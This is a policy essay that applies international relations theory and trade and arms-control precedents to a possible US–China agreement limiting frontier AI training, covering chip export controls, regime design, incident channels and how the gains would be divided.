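Most countries find it much more expensive to give up fossil fuels than CFCs. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, contained no trade penalty for staying out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one in 2015. *Earth stewardship* describes his proposal as a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits unavailable to outsiders, who could join by adopting climate-friendly policies.

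Nordhaus proposed that members of a climate club charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. This penalty would be broader than the Montreal Protocol's, which restricted trade only in ozone-depleting chemicals and related goods. In his simulations, even a small tariff could sustain a large club.

Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, and their targets can retaliate. Barrett (2008) had already warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that severe trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The G7 set up the Climate Club in 2022, but without Nordhaus's common tariff.

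A similar club for AI would need a much heavier penalty. A government that believes its security depends on advanced AI will not give up the technology to avoid a tariff of a few per cent. Losing access to advanced chips would matter far more.

### Why one racing state matters so much

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development can have the structure of a many-player Prisoners' Dilemma. On most of eight dimensions, Dasdan judges the conditions less favourable than they were for past arms control. He draws on models in which each of N actors bears only about 1/N of the harm it causes, so the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors. These models fit overfishing better than losing control of a superintelligence, which could harm each state just as badly no matter how many others there were.

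Barrett's model assumes that each state's restraint adds the same benefit, so it does not quite fit either. With superintelligence, a single state that raced could cause the catastrophe the others had tried to prevent. Restraint would then be worthwhile only if every capable state took part, which makes the situation a Stag Hunt with many hunters. Suppose a government thinks that each of its rivals is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest. With one rival, the chance that restraint succeeds is 90%. With four rivals it is 66%, and with nine it is 39%.

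The most important number is how many states could build a dangerous model. That number is small at present, since American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading models.

### Chips and the American rule of November 2026

The supply of chips is also concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in AI data centres, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need.

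An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule. Members would sell chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing only to states that kept within the limits, whether or not those states had signed. But all the important suppliers would have to take part. Oye pointed out that a single defecting supplier can give the target of an embargo the technology it needs. During the Cold War, Japan and the NATO countries coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. Its agreed list of banned goods made it fairly clear which sales would count as defection.

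The United States uses its position in the supply chain to hold China back. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy, and a new American rule on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

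Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the new American licensing rule for advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require licences because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

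The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. At 40% of their peak speed, these would take about 40 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, and more than two years to train a model like GPT-4. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them would be harder. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely.

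The American rule may slow Chinese developers, but it does not promise China access to chips in return for restraint, whereas a country could escape Montreal's trade bans by accepting the treaty's limits. The rule also gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, the United States will lose leverage it could have used to keep other states inside an agreement.

### Cheaper training and open weights

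More states will be able to build a given model as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, which is within the range of common estimates, a model that now requires 100 times a treaty's compute limit would fall under it in about four and a half years. Members could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more data centres.

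Open-weight models spread capabilities faster still. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so a state that could not have trained such a model can run it, adapt it and remove its safeguards. States cannot recall the copies through a later agreement. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, so governments would have little time to restrict publication after a dangerous capability first appeared. The November rule also formally ended an American control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. That control was part of a wider set that the Trump administration had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

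### Middle powers, and when two parties are enough

Most middle powers have no developers near the frontier, so their own restraint would add little. They matter more as suppliers, hosts of data centres and customers. The 20 governments that signed September's call for control of frontier AI did not threaten to withhold anything from states that refused.

Leicht's doubts about the leverage of middle powers are probably justified for any one acting alone, but a coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. A minimum participation clause would let each promise to give up sales only if the others did too. But these suppliers rely on American support for their security, so they are unlikely to cut off American companies. They could more plausibly refuse to supply newcomers after the United States and China had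 accepted limits.

The two leading powers can set up an incident channel without anyone else. They could probably also maintain a pause of several months alone, as long as no third state was close to building a dangerous model and both powers could control their own developers.

A longer pause would need more members. If training elsewhere kept getting more efficient at the rate above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 180 during Plan A's five-year pause, and states with quite small clusters could reach that capability. Countries that supply chips or host large data centres for foreign customers would therefore have to join at the start. Other states would have to join before they could train a dangerous model themselves.

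Many of those states would want something in return, as Pakistan's statement to the Security Council suggests. CFC users could switch to substitutes with help from the ozone fund, but a more capable AI model has no comparable substitute. The closest equivalent might be cheap access to existing models and to computing for permitted uses.

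## What international regimes add

An AI agreement that included chip suppliers, data-centre hosts and late joiners would require many separate bargains, and the parties would have to reopen some as the technology changed. States that expect to keep bargaining over one subject often build a regime for it. Regimes cannot force their members to do anything, but Keohane offered an explanation of why even governments that care only about themselves would spend money and effort on them.

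### Why good bargains fail

Keohane began with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase that seems to make institutions unnecessary. Soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes drying outside a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. If the law favoured the laundry, the factory would still stop the soot, but at its own expense.

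If states could bargain like this, conflicts would last only where their interests were truly opposed. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining, and governments have none of these. Keohane used an example from the economist George Akerlof to show how poor information prevents deals. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a defective one offers a low price for either. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, and deals that would have suited both sides never happen. A government whose promise is sincere but hard to check has the same problem as the owner of a sound car.

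In Keohane's account, regimes are useful because they bring states somewhat closer to the conditions that Coase assumed.

### How the trade regime works

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a set of rules that 23 countries agreed in 1947 and that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Because the rules required members to treat each other equally, two countries negotiating over steel did not first have to settle whether a concession would extend to the other members. They also had a place to meet and a secretariat to help. Negotiating the rules took a lot of work, but it made each later bargain easier to reach.

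The regime also made it easier to trade one concession for another. A trade ministry that handles both textiles and semiconductors can concede on textiles to gain on semiconductors. If separate ministries handled them, the textile ministry would lose from the deal and probably resist it. Keohane pointed out that governments often divide work among their departments along the same lines as international regimes. AI issues are not yet grouped this way. In Washington, the Treasury secretary proposed the incident channel to China, while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, so an offer of chips in return for inspections would need the agreement of both departments.

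Members of a regime also learn more about each other. Secretariats give every member the same figures, and officials who meet regularly find out how much support a policy has in the other government. Some even see each other's supposedly confidential papers, although Keohane noted that such contacts are often limited among the most senior officials. He thought open governments had an advantage in making believable promises. American officials complain about leaks, but these help foreigners judge whether a promise is serious, whereas they have to discount the promises of a secretive government. Openness can also expose confusion. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding probably left Chinese officials less sure of what the United States had promised.

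Retaliation explains little of how GATT worked. By the early 1980s, members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without success. Keohane thought reputation mattered more. Suppose a government protects its makers of nuts and bolts with an illegal quota. The rules make the quota a recognisable violation, so other members may trust the government less when it next asks them to open their markets to its semiconductors. Keohane compared this to societies without a state, where a bad reputation can be the main punishment for breaking a rule.

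Governments tried to avoid openly violating GATT's trade rules. In the 1970s, when the United States wanted to limit imports of manufactured goods, it often persuaded exporting countries to restrain their own sales. Import quotas would have been simpler and kept more of the profit at home, but they would have broken the rules more openly. Keohane took this as a sign that the rules had some force. It also shows how far governments can get around a rule while respecting its wording.

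Reputation works only if others can see what a government does. In an AI agreement, concern for reputation would do little to deter a training run that a government expected to keep secret.

### Linking one issue to another

A regime can also link issues, so that a government that cheats on one loses out on another. In a repeated game, restraint is worthwhile if δ is at least (DC − CC)/(DC − DD), and this condition shows when linking issues helps. Suppose two governments have an agreement on AI limits and another on trade. In the last row of the table, a breach of either agreement ends both, and the payoffs are added together.

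| | DC | CC | DD | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI limits alone | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Trade alone | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both, linked | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.38 |

A government with a δ of 0.4 would cheat on the AI limits on their own, but would keep both the AI and trade agreements if they were linked. Linking can also do harm, because a government with a δ of 0.3 would keep the trade agreement on its own but break both if they were linked. The United States and China would therefore put working trade at risk if they linked it to a shaky AI agreement.

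### Regimes without a dominant power

The United States led the creation of the postwar trade and monetary regimes. Many scholars concluded that an open world economy needs a hegemon, a state rich enough to bear much of the cost and strong enough to get others to take part. If a crude version of this view, known as hegemonic stability theory, were right, cooperation would have collapsed as American dominance faded in the 1970s.

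Keohane accepted that a hegemon can be crucial in creating a regime but argued that maintaining a regime is easier than creating one. He drew on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of a few large firms that dominate a market. The firms can settle into a pattern of frequent communication and close cooperation, or into one with little of either. Conditions have to improve a great deal before firms that cooperate little begin to cooperate closely, and worsen a great deal before they fall back. Governments similarly keep a regime that none of them would design in quite the same way today, because starting over would be so difficult.

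Trade figures from the time supported Keohane. Protection grew in textiles and steel, but the volume of rich countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. In every other year, exports grew faster than these countries' economies.

The later record is more mixed. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs that varied from country to country, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of equal treatment. Most other members kept trading with each other under WTO rules. The regime has partly outlasted the support of the United States, which built it, but it has not restrained the United States.

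No AI regime exists yet for inertia to sustain. Keohane thought a severe crisis could sometimes replace a hegemon in starting a regime. The oil crisis of 1973–74, for example, led importing countries to set up the International Energy Agency, whose members promised to share oil in an emergency. Leicht expects AI deals to begin in much the same way.

### Experts and the idea of arms control

*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) sorts explanations of how regimes form into three schools. One starts from interests and includes Keohane's theory. Another starts from power and includes hegemonic stability theory. The third starts from knowledge, and its members argue that governments need some theory of a problem before they know what they want from an agreement.

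Nuclear arms control illustrates this view. No two countries had fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on abstract theories and models of how one might begin and how to prevent it. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler argued that a community of American experts who developed these ideas played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Political leaders took up some of the ideas, which then became established and spread abroad.

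Missile defence shows how far apart states' views can be at first. In 1967, American leaders argued for limiting defences against missiles because such defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unpersuaded, since defences seemed to him plainly better than weapons of attack. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union may also have feared losing a race in defensive technology, so we cannot tell from the treaty alone how much the American argument mattered.

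Governments are again relying on theory, since nobody has experience of losing control of a superintelligent system. AI experts disagree about how likely that is and whether it deserves more attention than harms that are already happening. Adler's case suggests that such disagreement need not prevent cooperation, because the arms control experts were several factions that agreed on some things and opposed the same rivals. They still had to convince people in power on both sides.

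### Do institutions only reflect power?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued that institutions have very little influence of their own, and that the strongest states create and shape them to keep or increase their share of power. He thought NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he saw it as an American tool and credited the peace mainly to the balance of power between the two Cold War blocs. He accepted that rivals sometimes cooperate, as the superpowers did on arms control, but expected such deals to roughly match the distribution of power and to last only as long as they suited the parties.

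In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Keohane and Martin asked why governments would invest so much in international organisations if those organisations made no difference. They also recalled Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that the European Community would probably weaken after the Cold War and that NATO might fall apart. By 1995 both were taking in new members or preparing to. Ruggie (1995) added that American policymakers after the Second World War had wanted to build institutions as well as manage the balance of power, and that realists had opposed them for it.

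Keohane and Martin claimed that institutions make a difference in combination with power and interests, not that they can prevent war whatever the balance of power. A government that knows little about a rival has to plan for the worst, which may mean an arms build-up it would rather avoid. Institutions can provide better information, which makes less extreme policies possible, so they should matter in security as well as trade.

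Their best-documented example was the Falklands War of 1982. Britain wanted its European Community partners to impose sanctions on Argentina, but some faced strong opposition at home. According to Martin, the Community made it possible to link the sanctions to a dispute over budget contributions. Outside the Community, Britain got significant help only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, which waited until fighting had begun. Japan at first refused to help.

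The case shows an institution affecting what governments did, but these governments were allies that could trade concessions on many other issues. Washington and Beijing have far fewer issues on which to do so. NATO's survival counts against Mearsheimer's forecast, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since given the alliance a purpose any realist would recognise. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still describes competition between great powers as endemic.

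On AI, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Keohane and Martin agreed that states will not cooperate if they see nothing to gain from it, so neither side would expect an institution to get two governments in a Deadlock to cooperate. They would disagree about whether an institution could help two governments that both prefer restraint but cannot tell what the other is doing.

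### Choosing a design

If institutions matter, their design matters too. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assumed that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems. They identified five design features and conjectured when states would want more or less of each.

| Feature | What states decide | Some of the conjectures |
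|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | Narrower if cheating is tempting; wider if the gains are hard to divide |
| Scope | Which issues to cover | Broader if cheating is tempting or the gains are hard to divide |
| Centralisation | Whether one body gathers information, hosts talks or judges disputes | More if conduct is hard to observe or there are many parties |
| Control | Who votes and who can veto | Less for each state as numbers grow; more if the future is uncertain |
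| Flexibility | Whether and how the terms can change | More if the future is uncertain; less if there are many parties |

These pressures can conflict. States would be strongly tempted to cheat on an agreement to limit AI, which favours a small membership, but the gains would also be hard to divide, which favours a large one. Koremenos and colleagues suggested keeping membership small to deal with cheating and widening the agreement's scope to help divide the gains. The United States and China might therefore start alone but include chips or trade in the deal.

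A regime's entry requirements can also reveal a state's intentions. The WTO requires applicants to change important domestic laws, which a government is unlikely to do if it plans to ignore the rules. A company can sign the Paris Call without changing what it does, so its signature is weak evidence of its intentions.

### Agreements made to change

Uncertainty makes a permanent agreement risky. Suppose a ten-year agreement will be worth 10 a year to two governments together. One will gain 12 a year and the other will lose 2, but neither knows which it will be. If the agreement expires after two years, they can bargain again with better information. Suppose they then spend 3 each on the new negotiations and settle on 5 a year each.

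| | Ten-year total for the lucky government | Ten-year total for the unlucky one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for ten years | 120 | −20 | 50 |
| Renegotiated after two years | 61 | 33 | 47 |

A government that looked only at the average would choose the fixed agreement, but a cautious one would give up 3 to avoid the chance of losing 20.

Short agreements are also easier to negotiate in the first place, because states bargain less hard over terms they can soon revisit. The prospect of the next agreement still discourages cheating. But states can renegotiate too soon, before they can tell a lasting pattern from luck. Every round also gives members a chance to hold out for more, so large groups renegotiate less often. Commodity agreements with about forty members typically run for five to seven years, while the few large economies of the G7 revise their monetary agreements much more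 frequently.

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but it allows members to revise it as they learn. For the first thirty years, they could change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, any government with a vote could call for a review, where a majority could decide on changes.

Trade agreements often have escape clauses, which let a government suspend an obligation when, for instance, a surge of imports threatens an industry. Using the clause must carry some disadvantage, or governments will invoke it whenever a rule is inconvenient. Escape clauses are poorly suited to limits on AI because a year above a training limit might give a country a lead that others could not close, whereas a year of extra steel tariffs does little lasting damage. Scheduled reviews would be safer because any changes would apply to every party at the same time.

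Compute limits would need frequent revision as training becomes more efficient. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a year's delay would let developers stay within the old limit while building a model that had previously needed almost three times as much compute. Uncertain governments will want a veto over changes, but a veto would let any one of them cause such a delay. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have no such veto over tighter limits on chemicals it already controls, because a two-thirds vote binds all of them without a new round of ratification. Majority voting would not work in an AI agreement between two countries. Their agreement could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both agreed to leave it alone, so a deadlock would result in the stricter limit.

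### One institution or several

Many subjects have no single regime. In 2011 Keohane and the political scientist David Victor described the institutions dealing with climate change as a regime complex, meaning a loose set of bodies with overlapping tasks and no overall hierarchy. The UN climate treaties are at its centre. The Montreal Protocol now also limits some greenhouse gases, development banks pay for clean energy, and small groups of countries make their own deals.

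Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the main current UN climate treaty, each country sets its own emissions target and must submit a new one every five years. Each target is meant to go further than the last. Governments also review their collective progress every five years. The committee that oversees compliance cannot penalize countries. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while nearly all the other parties stayed.

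A regime complex lets governments make progress on one part of a problem while they are stuck on another, and a failure in one body does not necessarily undermine the others. Governments can also choose the body that best suits their interests. The countries that produce most patents took intellectual property to the WTO, although a specialised UN agency already covered it, because the WTO offered better enforcement.

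Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, described the bodies that dealt with AI as a weak regime complex. The bodies mostly worked separately, and their shared principles were vague. For example, all G20 members had endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU was moving to ban facial recognition on fairness grounds while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its tools into practice.

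Roberts and colleagues thought it more realistic to strengthen these bodies, and the links between them, than to create a powerful new one. Governments have since added China's new organisation, the US–China channel and the Paris Call. These additions make coordination more useful but also harder. The review *International AI Institutions* raises a middle option, in which a new body would steer the work of existing ones without replacing them.

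Others start from the problem and then choose the institution. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) uses rational design theory to argue for regimes that each deal with one kind of problem. Its main example is armed conflict, including autonomous weapons. It argues that governments have less to disagree about when the subject is narrow. But they also have fewer concessions to trade, so governments that cannot agree on weapons alone may have to add another issue to the negotiation.

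The climate model, in which countries set their own targets, has a more serious weakness for AI. Such targets are better than nothing for the climate because every tonne of emissions avoided helps a little, but a limit on AI training could fail if even one country set its own limit too high. Self-set targets would work better for reporting, testing and security against theft, where one government's efforts are useful even if others do less.

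### What can start before any limits exist

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Members have tested the same models and compared their results. Agreeing on how to test is mostly a coordination problem, because no member gains by measuring a model differently from the others. A later agreement on limits would need common measurements, and officials who already trusted each other's methods could settle disputes about those measurements faster. The network does little for the most important relationship, the one with China, because China was not a founding member.

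The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could fill part of that gap. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union adopted rules and signals to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking each other. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

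American and Chinese officials could begin in the same way, by agreeing to report a few kinds of incident to each other within a fixed time and meeting regularly to review them. A common reporting format would help. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would include a standard incident database and a register of the most important AI systems.

Each report would also be evidence of whether the government that sent it can be trusted. Admitting an embarrassing failure before a rival found out would make a government's next report easier to believe, while being caught hiding a serious incident would make its later promises about training limits harder to believe.

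## Dividing the gains

Two governments can trust each other's promises, both prefer an agreement to none, and still fail to reach one. Negotiators can usually write an agreement in several ways, and the version that is best for one side is rarely best for the other.

Economists picture the best available agreements as a curve called the Pareto frontier. At any point on it, one side can do better only if the other does worse. Keohane's theory is mostly about how better information and monitoring help states reach the frontier. In a 1991 article on global communications, Krasner argued that states had mainly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that relative power had decided the outcome. Power was very uneven in radio broadcasting and in remote sensing, the observation of other countries from satellites. States also disagreed on basic principles in both fields, so the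 stronger ones did as they pleased and no regime formed. Where power was more even, as in telecommunications, states built regimes and revised them when new technology gave some states more leverage.

### Holding out for better terms

Oye and Stein sorted international problems into different games. Fearon thought that almost every attempt at cooperation has the same two stages, in which states first bargain over which deal to have and then enforce it.

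In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Each state prefers a different one, but both would rather have either deal than none. They hold out until one gives in, and both go without the benefits of an agreement while they wait. Then they play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma on the terms they have chosen.

A long shadow of the future makes the deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. If an agreement will last for decades, the better version pays out for decades and is worth a long wait. A patient state also loses little by conceding next year instead of now. In the slowest equilibrium that involves waiting, the average delay is

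(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are what one state gets each year from its better and worse deals, and the other state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. The discount rate is r, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, and c₁ and c₂ are both 5.

| Yearly discount rate (r) | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
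|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

The result is less certain if the states can settle on terms between their two positions. Some bargaining models then predict immediate agreement, while others still predict long delays because a state that can tolerate delay holds out to prove it.

Fearon's main case was the early Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." Another scholar, Matthew Evangelista, had concluded that American officials were in a Deadlock, meaning that they preferred the arms race to any agreement they could get. Fearon thought they found the race costly but were holding out for better terms.

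Monitoring was also an obstacle in the 1950s, because the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles from space. The hardest arguments in the talks that led to the 1972 SALT agreements were then about which missiles to count, how many each side could have, and where each could put its missile defences. Trade negotiators have also bargained hard over terms. In 1967, they made the key concessions of one GATT round just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out.

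Governments have little reason to haggle over a deal they don't expect anyone to enforce. They may negotiate for show or sign something vague, which fairly describes most AI declarations since 2023. Hard bargaining over the terms of a limit on AI would therefore be a mildly encouraging sign that governments expect it to be enforced.

A government may also avoid looking eager for an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, pointed out that a rival can demand political concessions from a government that plainly wants one. He saw the same problem in the crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing, because the more the Americans stress its importance, the better China can show resolve by not answering. Washington also proposed the new AI incident channel, which could have the same problem. Other governments can help a little by making the first proposal,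 so that neither rival has to ask. Britain could do this with its Manchester Compact.

In larger groups, a state that holds out risks being left out of the agreement. When talks on the European single market stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany hinted that they might go ahead without Britain. That threat could work on many countries in an AI negotiation, but not on the United States or China, because a limit that left out either one would achieve little.

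### When the rival gains more

A government may refuse a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that Keohane and others had overlooked this obstacle. Under anarchy, today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so states watch what they gain compared with what the other side gains. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

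U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is how much it cares about the gap. If V is 2 and W is 4, then U is 2 − 2k. The state accepts the deal if k is below 1 and refuses it if k is above 1. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between enemies.

The formula implies that a state will accept some deals in which its partners gain more, although Grieco wrote that a state would turn down such deals or limit its part in them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gave the example of a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. With a k of 0.7, U is 0.5, just above zero, so the state still accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had neglected what happens without a deal. A country facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it.

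The two states can also divide the gains differently. If the state that gains 4 pays the other 1, both end up with 3, and U is 3 for each, however large k is. Concern about relative gains can therefore block an agreement only if something prevents such a payment or makes it dangerous.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traced states' concern about others gaining more to the constraints they face. The concern arises when a state could use its larger gain to attack the other with acceptable losses. The gap matters much less if war would also ruin the attacker. This would explain why Canada does not worry that the United States will use larger gains from their trade to invade, while rivals with armies on a shared border may worry a great deal about unequal gains.

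Snidal replied to Grieco that the concern weakens as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals. With one rival, the deal above leaves it 2 behind. If a second rival stands outside the deal and gains nothing, the rivals' average falls to 2, which equals the state's own gain. If the state refuses the deal, its rivals may also make one with each other. Snidal accepted that the concern can seriously impede cooperation between two states. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about gaps.

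Trade talks provide little evidence that governments fear what a partner will do with its gains. Grieco had studied talks between the United States and the European Community on trade barriers other than tariffs. Fearon accepted that both had bargained hard for advantage, but found little sign that either feared the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. A government can want a bigger share of a deal without fearing its partner.

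AI is a harder case than trade in nearly every respect. Two countries are far ahead of the rest, they are military rivals, and many people in both expect AI to change the balance of power. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect a smaller k, as long as both countries can still retaliate.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

A payment is dangerous if it makes the recipient stronger, because the recipient can then ask for more and no court can hold it to the original terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how this inability to make a binding promise can lead two states to go to war even when each knows everything relevant about the other.

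Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for ten years, and one of them is declining. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80% chance of taking everything, but the war destroys a fifth of the value, so it can expect 64 a year, or 640 in total. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 50%, and it can expect 40 a year from fighting.

Both states would do better with a peaceful split of 70 and 30 than with war. Over the ten years, the declining state would get 700 and the rising state 300, whereas a war now would give the rising state only 160. But after the first year, the rising state could expect 40 a year from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 30. In the worst case, it would push the declining state down to 40 a year. Even if the rising state gave up the entire 100 in the first year, the declining state could count on only 100 + (9 × 40), or 460, so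 it fights.

A slower change would leave room for a deal. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 78%, waiting could be worth about 660. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war, including preventive attacks and disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel.

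Chips and access to leading models affect future strength in the same way. If the United States sold China advanced chips in exchange for accepting a limit, China could later use the chips to catch up and ask for new terms. China has its own worry, that the United States might use a lead preserved by the limit to improve its weapons or find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Better inspections would not remove either worry, because neither depends on secret cheating.

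A lead can be useful to a state even without a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled states whose arms also affect how they settle disputed issues. A government that gave up a lead in AI might expect to do worse in later disputes over trade or Taiwan, and would want something in return for that too.

### Selling a deal at home

Governments also have to satisfy people in their own country. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support they need. He used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a government's domestic groups would accept. Negotiators can succeed only if the governments' win-sets overlap.

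Putnam's opening example was the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Both policies had supporters at home who had been unable to win on their own, and the international deal gave them the extra support they needed.

A small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. An American president can tell Beijing that the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, would never accept a particular term. But if both governments have small win-sets, they may find no terms that satisfy everyone. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, which a successor can abandon more easily. China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they need the cooperation of the party, the armed forces and the companies. Foreign governments know less about what those groups would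 accept.

Voters and legislators may trust a deal more if it comes from a leader known for distrusting the other side, as when Nixon went to China in 1972. Trump has rejected global control of AI, so he might find it easier to win support for a limit than a president who had always wanted one. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) argues that dovish presidents, who lack this reputation, can make up for it by making deals with other elites. Obama, for instance, backed costly modernisation of American nuclear weapons while he sought Senate votes for the New START treaty in 2010. A president who needed votes for an AI limit might similarly promise more money for military AI, which would make the limit less attractive to China.

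### What a freeze would give each side

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. A freeze starting today would preserve that lead for as long as it lasted. China would give up its chance to catch up, so it might ask for payment or access to American technology. A cap at today's American level would instead let Chinese developers catch up over the next eight months while the Americans waited, so the United States would give up its lead.

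How much each side gives up by accepting a freeze depends on how it expects the gap between them to change without one. China would give up a lot if it expects its own chip industry to close the gap, but a freeze would protect it if it expects American export controls to widen the gap. The United States would give up more if it expects its lead to grow than if it expects China to catch up. A deal is easiest if each side fears losing ground without one, and hardest if each expects its position to improve.

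The same limit affects countries unequally. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, existing applications would stay in use, so the country with better models and more chips to run them would keep that advantage.

Some Americans appear to see little need to make concessions for a deal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong chip controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. Washington could then control frontier development through its own laws. This reasoning resembles Dulles's in 1955 and depends on a forecast that could turn out just as badly. The American AI plan of 2025 called for denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing power.

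China has asked for roughly the reverse. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. It also called for developing countries to have a greater voice. Chatham House reports that many of those countries put access to computing and data ahead of rules, and that worries about access have also made middle powers less keen on strict governance. But the two governments' accounts of their September summit do not mention limits on developers or what either would want in exchange.

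### Ways to pay

**Sharing benefits.** The country with the best models could give other countries cheap access to them, or share the medicines and other products the models help create. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return they received a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain.

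China would have a similar reason to doubt an American promise of access, since a later administration could withdraw it after Chinese developers had fallen behind. Monthly instalments would help, because either side could stop when the other did.

**Relaxing chip controls.** Chips are probably what China would value most, and Washington has already shown that it will trade them. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. But offering chips in exchange for a limit has the flaw that Powell's theory points to, because the United States could not take them back and they would help China to race if the agreement collapsed.

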